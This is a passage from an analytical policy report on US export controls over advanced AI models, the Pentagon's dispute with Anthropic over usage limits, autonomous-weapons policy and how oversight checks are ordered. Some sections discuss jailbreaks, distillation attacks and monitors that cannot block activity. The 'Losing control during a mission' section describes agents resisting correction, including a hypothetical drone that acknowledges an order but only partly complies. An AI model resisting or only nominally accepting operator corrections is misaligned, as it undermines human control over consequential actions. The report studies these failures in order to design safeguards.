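3. Releasing it to a foreign person is an export.

Lutnick relied on two powers to impose the license requirement, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Commerce had never used the second power before, an expert told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Both powers apply to exports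 and similar transfers, so the government can rely on neither if using a model is not such a transfer.

### Whether a model is controlled technology

Rozenshtein calls a model's weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mostly affect foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them directly, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

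Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, not just their weights. Mayer Brown says that would be a first for Commerce. Under the EAR's definition, technology must be required to develop, produce or use some item, but the letter did not identify such an item for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The definition includes the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, long before AI systems of this kind existed.

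The government did not need to list the models on the Commerce Control List, because section 744.22 also covers unlisted items. It could describe a model as weights plus the software that runs them, which reasonably describes a file that someone might steal or sell. Under that description, the premise holds only for a transfer of the file.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have avoided the EAR through an exception for widely disseminated software. The exception fits Fable 5 poorly, because Anthropic offered the public use of the model but not a copy, and it keeps the weights secret. It also fits Mythos 5 poorly, because only selected partners could use that model.

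### Whether access releases the model

A release has to reveal the technology to someone. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. According to the Harvard essay, it is a stretch to call this a release of the model.

BIS's advice on cloud computing is consistent with this. In 2008 a company asked whether the EAR applied to renting out computing capacity over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that it did not, because the provider was not sending the customer any commodity, software or technology. The provider also had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. That advice gave cloud companies little reason to build the nationality check that Anthropic later needed.

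Under the 2009 opinion, a provider still makes an export if it sends a customer controlled software or instructions. Even when the EAR do not cover a service, a US person needs a license to provide it if they know it will directly assist with chemical or biological weapons, or with missiles in certain countries. The opinion does not mention cyberattacks among the activities that trigger this license requirement.

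A later opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is closer to the case of an AI model because the provider supplied the software as well as the computer. Foreign users ran applications on a US server without downloading them, and BIS found no export of software. It reached the same result for restricted encryption software used by foreign governments, and said there was no basis for a license requirement. By this reasoning, a foreign user who prompts a model on a US server doesn't receive the model. But BIS added that technology might be exported in such a setting, so someone could still argue that the model's answers are exports of technology.

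DeButts (2014) wrote that the opinion completed the guidance on how companies could deliver cloud services abroad without export authorization. Mayer Brown reports that companies across the industry have relied on it, the 2009 opinion and a third from 2011, and that all three were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

The opinions are strong evidence of how BIS understood its rules, but they do not settle the question. BIS wrote each one for a single company, based on the facts that company supplied, and warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The provider in the 2009 opinion could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic screens prompts and answers. BIS may also change its interpretation, but a private letter to Anthropic was a poor way to warn all other cloud providers that they might no longer be able to rely on the old advice.

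In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority by extending export controls to foreign remote access, but the bill has not become law. BIS had advocated for it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This suggests that BIS doubted its existing power, though it may have believed it had the power and wanted a clearer statute to avoid lawsuits.

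### The distillation argument

The government's best reply is that users can copy a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a group sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models this way. If enough answers can transfer most of what makes a model valuable, it seems arbitrary to control only the weights.

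The Harvard essay makes two objections. The first is that BIS has said potential access to technology is not a release. The second compares a model to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule covers only source code and technology, even though an engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, work out the human-readable source code from object code.

The comparison with object code is more useful to a Canadian engineer in Ohio than to one in Toronto. The rule on releases to foreign persons inside the United States does not cover object code, but sending a program abroad can still be an export.

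A better reason to doubt the distillation argument is that it doesn't fit the order's scope. Distillation takes a huge number of queries, so the argument would support a limit on queries, or a license for customers who want to exceed it, but it gives little reason to stop a foreign employee from asking one question.

### Individual answers as technology

Rozenshtein argues that an individual output can be controlled "technology," which could include working instructions for cyberattack software. This theory avoids the question of whether the model itself was released, because the user clearly receives the output.

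This theory would justify controlling certain answers but would not by itself justify banning every foreign user, since most of them ask about other things. Rozenshtein says that Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on how well the safeguards work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

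The letter does not seem to rest on this theory. According to the Harvard essay, the letter named the two models but did not mention individual outputs or any controlled items the models might help someone build. The essay adds that answers nobody has requested yet are, at most, potential access.

### Whether release to a foreign person is an export

The last premise has the firmest legal basis. For people inside the United States, it restates the deemed export rule, which Congress appears to have accepted.

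But the rule assigns each release to a country. Giving technology to a Canadian developer is an export to Canada, and section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce often uses is-informed letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

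The government could defend the rule's worldwide scope by citing the risk of diversion. A Chinese agency could use a front company in Canada, or pay a contractor there to relay its prompts, instead of opening an account in Beijing. Section 744.22 covers that risk as well as direct sales, so a worldwide rule is not absurd. The government would have more trouble explaining why Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom Commerce exempted two weeks later, posed the same risk as an unvetted contractor.

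Other laws might not have worked better. The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia under its sanctions powers, which cover services more easily than the EAR do. But the statute behind those powers forbids controls on "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify.

### Speed and fair process

The case for acting at once is that some harm is irreversible. If a foreign intelligence service used a jailbroken model to find unknown flaws in a power grid, ending its access a month later would not erase what it had learned. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Public rulemaking would have been slow, and explaining the rule might have drawn attention to the weakness.

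The administration also had wider worries about who was using the models. According to a press report reproduced by the Office of Representative Liccardo, officials had grown concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos. In the office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for the factual basis of the order.

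Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wants Congress to create a transparent, fair and clear process based on technical facts. The June 12 letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one, because nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping Fable 5 on sale is a reason to want independent tests, but it does not refute this argument.

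The suspension also harmed security. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating. The need for speed can justify a brief emergency suspension on limited evidence, but that justification weakens each day as the government has more time to share its evidence and narrow the order.

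The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act sets out for controls on emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July, BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters do not require one. That answer may be enough for section 744.22, but it does not explain how Commerce could also use its emerging-technology power without following the Act's process for it.

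A shared measure of severity would make such disputes easier to resolve. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort those attacks need, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion based on Anthropic's evidence but high based on Sacks's description, so the scale is useful only if an independent party does the scoring.

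### The voluntary review in the June 2 order

Ten days before the letter, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, which takes a different approach. It directs agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Officials and the developer can then choose trusted partners for early access.

A developer that cooperates with the government before a release can still receive an order afterward. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release. The letter arrived three days after the release.

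The framework is also less voluntary than its name suggests. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that BIS can restrict the spread of a model whose developer does not use the order's process, and that companies now know this. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared the partners' names with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step.

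In an August letter, five senators asked the administration what standards it applies and how a company can respond, including questions about notice, deadlines, the chance to submit technical evidence, and appeals (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They want Congress to write the framework into law. They warn that customers who fear losing US models without notice may switch to Chinese ones, and mention that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. That rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show whether any customers switched.

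### The November rule on computing power

BIS later addressed remote access to hardware as well. A company based in China needs a license to buy the most advanced US chips, but it could rent time on the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since November 19, restricts such rentals.

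An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center abroad if it knows the center will provide a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau, and companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

The threshold uses total processing performance (TPP), BIS's existing measure of a chip's computing power. If covered customers have access to n₁ chips with a rating of T₁, n₂ chips with a rating of T₂, and so on, the total is:

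A = n₁T₁ + n₂T₂ + …

A license is required when A is more than 12,000,000. For chips rated at 16,000, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, that means more than 750 chips. WilmerHale calls this threshold notably low because an earlier rule would have let exporters send more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a license.

The table applies the test to a hypothetical data center in Ireland that is buying chips rated at 16,000, assuming the exporter knows who the data center's customers are.

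| Customer | Chips used | Total | License required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French company with some Chinese employees | 2,000 | None counted | No |
| Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen | 700 | 11.2 million | No |
| The same subsidiary, after expanding | 800 | 12.8 million | Yes |
| Two subsidiaries of different Chinese companies | 400 each | 12.8 million | Yes |
| Chinese-owned online shop, for product recommendations only | 2,000 | Exempt use | No, if the exporter reports it |
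| French company that uses the chips to run a model for a Chinese company | 2,000 | Uncertain | Possibly |

The rule also adds up computing power across linked data centers, which share work and resources as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them.

Suppliers have to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a violation if a foreign data center cannot or will not provide enough information. This is a heavy burden for a chip seller, which may have no contract with the data center's customers and no right to see their records.

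The obligations continue after delivery. If the Irish center starts within the limits and later takes on a large Chinese customer, its operator needs a license, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Centers that already exceeded the threshold when the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files reports.

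### Where the compute rule is legally stronger

The November rule avoids the weakest premise of the June directive because it does not require BIS to show that renting a chip releases anything to the customer. Chips are physical goods that cross a border, and BIS has long set conditions on how buyers use them.

The rule's legal basis is weaker when an operator already has the chips. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even though the hardware doesn't move and the operator only signs a contract with a new customer. WilmerHale questions whether existing law allows BIS to regulate this service, which a 2009 BIS opinion had placed outside the EAR. The firm also points out that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that makes the 90-day license necessary.

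The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change.

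### What remains unsettled for models

The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. Removing that text deleted 4E091, the classification for model weights.

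Weights therefore no longer have their own entry on the control list. BIS could still send any developer a letter like the June directive, because Lutnick relied on powers that do not depend on a list entry. The developer would have the same objections that Anthropic's customer raised.

The November rule also does not decide whether answering a prompt is an export. If a Chinese company uses a model on servers in Virginia, nobody has exported the chips, so the rule does not appear to apply. The French company in the table is a harder case, because WilmerHale reads the rule as covering a permitted customer that trains or provides models for a company in an embargoed country, if the exporter knows about it. The exemption for recommendation tools supports this reading, since it does not cover systems that generate new content.

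If that reading is correct, someone has to work out how much computing power a customer receives by sending prompts. Thousands of users may share the same chips, and one customer's share can change from minute to minute. A provider could count every chip that might process the customer's prompts, but that would put small customers over the threshold. It could instead estimate actual use, but a chip exporter could not verify the estimate.

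The two measures also restrict access on different grounds. In June, Legion's Canadian developers lost access because of their nationality, regardless of where their employer was located. Under the November rule, their access would depend on where their employer's ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of their nationality. A provider that wants to avoid another total shutdown would have to record each user's nationality, location and employer's ultimate parent headquarters, and be able to block one group without blocking the others.

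Companies that run agents on someone else's model need a plan for losing access to it. If the model that reviews an agent's risky actions becomes unavailable, the enforcement point should hold those actions until a person or another tested model can review them.

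## Military and civilian use: who decides what is permitted

In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use Anthropic's models. Earlier that year, the two had fought over whether Anthropic could restrict the government's military use of a general-purpose model that the company also sells to ordinary businesses. With such products, it is impossible to tell from the software alone whether a use is civilian or military.

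### How a civilian system becomes military

A civilian AI system can become a military one if its data, customer or task changes. The table gives invented examples for three kinds of agent.

| Civilian agent | New data | New customer | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts ships in satellite images for an insurer | Labeled images of warships | A navy that wants to count merchant ships | Find air-defense batteries and report their coordinates |
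| Plans truck deliveries for supermarkets | Positions of army units | An army that wants food delivered to its barracks | Keep guns at the front supplied with ammunition |
| Looks for flaws in its client's network | A map of a foreign power grid's control network | A defense ministry that wants its own network tested | Find a way to shut the grid down |

A new customer may change very little, as when the army's barracks get the same service as the supermarkets. A new task matters more, but it may not appear in the tool call, just as a drone's payload may not. New data can change the effect of the same call. After someone trains the image agent on warships, "count the ships in this port" can produce a report on a fleet.

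The change can also be gradual. Project Maven, a US military program, began by turning large volumes of sensor data into intelligence. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how military AI has since grown from narrow image recognition into targeting support and planning. An organization that approved an image agent for one task should therefore review it again when the task changes, even if the software is the same.

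Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that data is the most neglected of these routes. Companies collect personal information to target advertisements and answer searches, and commercial models train on some of it. Armed forces or their adversaries can then adapt those models to identify and track people, and use the results in surveillance systems and target lists. *Mind the Gap* criticizes policymakers for concentrating on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons when armed forces already use AI for surveillance and targeting. It proposes removing personal data from training sets, and says military systems may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial models.

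The paper's main precedents are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems used in Gaza that relied on error-prone predictions from personal data. They show that personal data can contribute to targeting, but the paper acknowledges that none of them is a general-purpose commercial model. It presents an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't establish how much a commercial model adds to what a military could learn by buying the same data from a broker. If the paper's concern is right, checks on tool calls can only partly address it, because a decision point that refuses a request to locate a named person cannot remove what the model has already learned about that person.

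### Customer, end use and force

A military customer, a military end use and a decision to use force need different checks.

An army hospital that uses the delivery agent to order medicine is a military customer with a medical purpose. The supplier has to verify the hospital's identity and check whether the law restricts sales to it.

A trading company that uses the image agent to find air-defense batteries for an army is a civilian customer with a military end use. Verifying the company's identity would not reveal that end use, so the supplier needs evidence of the purpose, such as the contract behind the order. A sale abroad may also fall under the license rules for military end uses.

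A decision to use force concerns one target at one time, so an approved customer with a valid license could still be about to fire on an ambulance. Someone with the legal authority to order the attack must use current information to judge what the target is, who is nearby and whether the attack is lawful. As with any meaningful approval, that person also needs enough time to decide and the freedom to refuse.

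The third check is easy to miss when an agent only makes recommendations. Suppose the image agent sends an officer 100 sets of coordinates, and the officer has ten minutes to approve them for attack. That leaves six seconds for each, so the agent has in effect chosen the targets. The same coordinates could help a relief convoy avoid danger, so there has to be a check between the report and the order to fire, as well as one on the report itself.

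### The two uses Anthropic excluded

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the events that followed, most of which the two sides agree on.

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the department's work was looser than the commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those two prohibitions were in force.

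That fall, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

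At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, because using the Act would have meant the company was essential to national security.

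Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on X. Hegseth also barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal decisions on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Anthropic what appeared to be new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

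Other developers have been more willing to accept the department's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "safety layer" in that agreement "safety theater", according to a press account of an internal memo. Amodei runs a competitor, so his remark is weak evidence of how well the layer works. However, some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the opening of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

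### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the decisions in different courts.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026, by 2–1 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
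| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a fair process. She held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

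Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that training restrictions into Claude amounts to "manipulating" it under section 4713, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that "manipulating" does not require a bad motive. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

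Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority's reading could cover many suppliers, because nearly every commercial model is trained to refuse some requests. Those suppliers would then be protected mostly by the other findings the secretary must make, such as that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

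The department can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government or from contractors' other business.

The D.C. case is still pending. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case. The prediction is based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive, which is weak evidence for a forecast.

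### The argument for state control

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a secretary of war, and courts can try a commander for an unlawful order, but none of them chose the executives of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI's Joel Thayer says a company is free to decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

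Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any say over operations beyond its usage policies. Still, such a procedure would give the supplier final approval, even when a commander needed to defend a base against approaching missiles. The two sides should therefore settle any exceptions before they deploy the system.

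### The argument for supplier limits

Anthropic argues first that a supplier knows where its product fails. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Similarly, a brake manufacturer could reasonably refuse to sell brakes for an aircraft they were not designed to stop, even if the buyer accepted the risk.

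Anthropic made a different argument about surveillance. It said that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On this view, a promise to use Claude only lawfully offers little protection where the law is out of date.

Anthropic also appealed to its own values, and Amodei offered to help the department switch suppliers if Anthropic was the wrong one. In its request for rehearing, the company argues that the ruling exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials support the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

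Tests could settle part of the disagreement about autonomous weapons, since reliability is measurable and the department already evaluates each model. How much surveillance the law should allow is a question for Congress that tests cannot answer. A contract clause is a poor substitute for legislation because the department can avoid the clause by changing suppliers. But the accountability argument is also weaker for secret programs, because voters cannot judge uses they never hear about.

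Each side can respect the other's freedom to walk away. The courts are still considering the harder question of what the government may do to a company that refuses.

### What a supplier can enforce on a classified network

Anthropic has much less control over Claude Gov, the version of its model for the government's national security users, than over commercial Claude. Safeguards on commercial Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

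Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. The model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. These facts come mostly from Anthropic's declarations, but the government offered no evidence against them. The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, and later argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" update.

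The ban on mass surveillance was therefore only a contract term. If an analyst asked Claude Gov to compile files on 10,000 Americans, Anthropic would receive no alert. The model might refuse if its training covered the request, or the department's own rules might block it. If neither happened, Anthropic could learn of the breach only from someone else.

A supplier exerts its influence before delivery, through training, contract terms and the choice of whether to provide a new version. The two courts could therefore describe Anthropic's power differently. Lin considered what the company could do to a model already in use, while the D.C. Circuit considered how it designs the model.

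Built-in refusals are also imprecise. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. To enforce a limit more precisely, the two sides would need a check inside the classified network, run by someone with clearance who does not report to the users. An inspector general's office might be able to run the check.

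### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The department has its own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The version it issued in January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, and it does not require a person to approve each shot. Its main requirements are:

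- Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The department must test weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further instructions.
- People who authorize or operate the weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.
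- Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some defenses that operators supervise, such as those against sudden mass attacks, are exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The word "appropriate" lets the amount of human judgment vary with the weapon and the situation. An autonomous weapon could satisfy the directive and still violate Anthropic's contract terms, so the company was asking for more than the department's policy required. The department can also amend the directive without Congress. A supplier that gave up its contract clause and relied on the directive would have no say in later versions.

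The directive covers few of the military uses described earlier. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would not apply to an agent that searches a power grid for flaws. An agent that plans ammunition deliveries is not a weapon system, and neither is the image agent unless the military builds it into one.

### Losing control during a mission

A weapon can pass its reviews and still become hard to control in use. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways this could happen with AI agents and proposes a preventive measure for each.

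| Failure | What goes wrong | Preventive measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the operator | Compare its reading of sample orders with the intended meaning, including when an adversary has planted false information |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but barely changes its behavior | Before deployment, measure how much corrections actually change |
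| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgment | Make it report its confidence and sources, flag disagreements and obey explicit overrides within fixed safety limits |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small actions add up to something nobody can undo | Limit the total irreversibility of its actions |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | Require regular status reports, and allow only reversible actions if one is missed |
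| Cascade severance | One compromised agent makes the others defensive, until the group stops responding | Make agents report anomalies to operators instead of reacting on their own |

The fourth measure is a budget. Each tool call a has a score ι(a) from 0 (fully reversible) to 1, and the system adds them up:

I = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When I reaches the budget set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. This could catch a harmful series of individually permitted steps. But since no action can score more than 1, an agent with a budget of 5 could take five completely irreversible actions before it had to pause. The budget therefore cannot replace separate approval for each use of force.

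To detect a loss of control, Sahoo combines six measurements, one for each failure, into a Control Quality Score:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Each n runs from 0 to 1, so the score equals the worst of the six. The system also sends occasional probes, which are small, harmless corrections that the agent cannot tell apart from real orders.

The corrective measures depend on the score. Above 0.8 the mission continues normally, and between 0.6 and 0.8 the operators check more often. Below 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions, below 0.4 each action needs explicit authorization, and below 0.2 the agents switch to a predefined safe behavior. Software outside the agents enforces the restrictions. Operators can also reset an agent's beliefs or isolate agents that have stopped responding.

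Sahoo illustrates this with a hypothetical mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. An adversary feeds them false sensor data, three of them come to believe there is a valuable target, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander orders them to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but makes only 40% of the required change, the score drops to 0.58, and the system limits all the drones to reversible actions. After the commander resets that drone's beliefs, the score recovers to 0.86.

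Some of these numbers conflict with the formulas. Partway through the mission, 71% of the irreversibility budget remains, but the final score of 0.86 requires at least 86% to remain. Because the budget counts all past actions, the remaining share can't rise to that level unless the commander more than doubles the budget. Sahoo also divides the disobedient drone's correction rating by a target of 0.6, which gives 0.67, but doesn't adjust the scenario's other correction ratings this way. Without the adjustment, the score would have fallen to 0.40, on the edge of the level where every action needs authorization.

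These errors are easy to fix, but they show how much the framework depends on choices that only a working system would test. Sahoo has not tested the framework on real agents, and some measurements may be difficult to make during a mission. For example, to rate a correction, the system needs a number for how much the commander wanted the behavior to change.

### Keeping the final decision with the state

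Wei and Shu consider what a military should control when a company supplies the model. Their goal is "decision sovereignty", meaning that the state keeps authority over which outputs may inform an action, which model and version to use, what restrictions to apply, what to log and who gives final approval. In their design, commercial models only analyze information and sit behind a layer of state-owned software that applies the rules, so the military can switch models without rewriting the rules.

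They argue that having a "human in the loop" does not guarantee human authority. A system should have four properties:

- **Contestability:** authorized people can reject or override an output without disrupting the work.
- **Traceability:** they can see which model, version, data and rules produced it.
- **Escalation:** ambiguous or serious cases automatically go to a higher level of review.
- **Non-self-execution:** an output cannot directly trigger force, coercion or another action of strategic consequence.

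If the image agent reported an air-defense battery, an officer could see which images led to the report and reject it. An uncertain identification would go to a more senior officer. The report could never trigger a missile launch by itself, which makes this property stricter than Directive 3000.09.

Wei and Shu have not tested their framework either. They describe their argument as "conceptual rather than experimental", and they withhold the technical details of their own design as trade secrets, so outsiders cannot check whether it would work.

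The design would also mostly favor the government in its dispute with suppliers, since the state would write and enforce the rules. The government could not force a model to perform a task it is trained to refuse, but the military could send the task to another model. This would protect commanders from a supplier's change of policy but leave citizens exposed to state surveillance, because the officials who want the surveillance may also control the rules. The logs would help protect citizens only if a court, an inspector or a congressional committee could read them.

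## Putting the checks in order

A company that uses identity checks, rules, risk tiers and human review has to decide what order to run them in. The order affects the total work, because once a request fails one check, the company can skip the rest. Some checks also depend on the result of another. For example, a program cannot look up the license requirement for a drawing until it has the drawing's classification and destination.

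### The cheapest order

Suppose every request must pass all the checks, and the process stops at the first failure. If c is the cost of a check and q is the share of requests it stops, the expected cost per request is:

c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)c₃ + …

The first check runs on every request, but the second runs only on those that pass the first, so the order affects the total cost. Suppose an automatic screen costs $0.01 and stops 5% of requests, while a human review costs $20 and stops 10%. Screening first costs 0.01 + 0.95 × 20, or $19.01 per request. The reverse order costs 20 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about $20.01. Over 10,000 requests, screening first saves almost $10,000, and the same requests pass either way.

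If the checks are independent, the cheapest order is ascending c/q, the cost per request stopped. *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026) proves this by comparing two neighboring checks, A and B. Running A first costs c_A + (1 − q_A)c_B, and running B first costs c_B + (1 − q_B)c_A, so A should go first when c_A/q_A is smaller than c_B/q_B. Each swap of neighbors that are in the wrong order lowers the cost, until all the checks are in ascending order. In the example, the screen's ratio is $0.20 and the review's is $200.

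Sorting checks by price alone can put them in the wrong order. A $1 check that stops 1% of requests costs $100 per request stopped, while a $5 check that stops 20% costs $25. Running the $1 check first costs an average of $5.95 per request, compared with $5.80 when the $5 check runs first.

Real checks often stop some of the same requests. This overlap can change the best order if there are three or more checks, but not if there are two, because then the cost depends only on the share of requests that the first one stops. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review, reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when the results can depend on each other in any way, so no known method is fast for every large case. But a company with eight checks has only 40,320 possible orders, and a computer can calculate the cost of each one from past requests. The company would need some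 requests on which it ran every check, because a process that stops at the first failure produces no data on the later checks.

### When safety or law overrides cost

A check that the law requires must run even if it almost never stops an action. Its high ratio is a reason to run it late.

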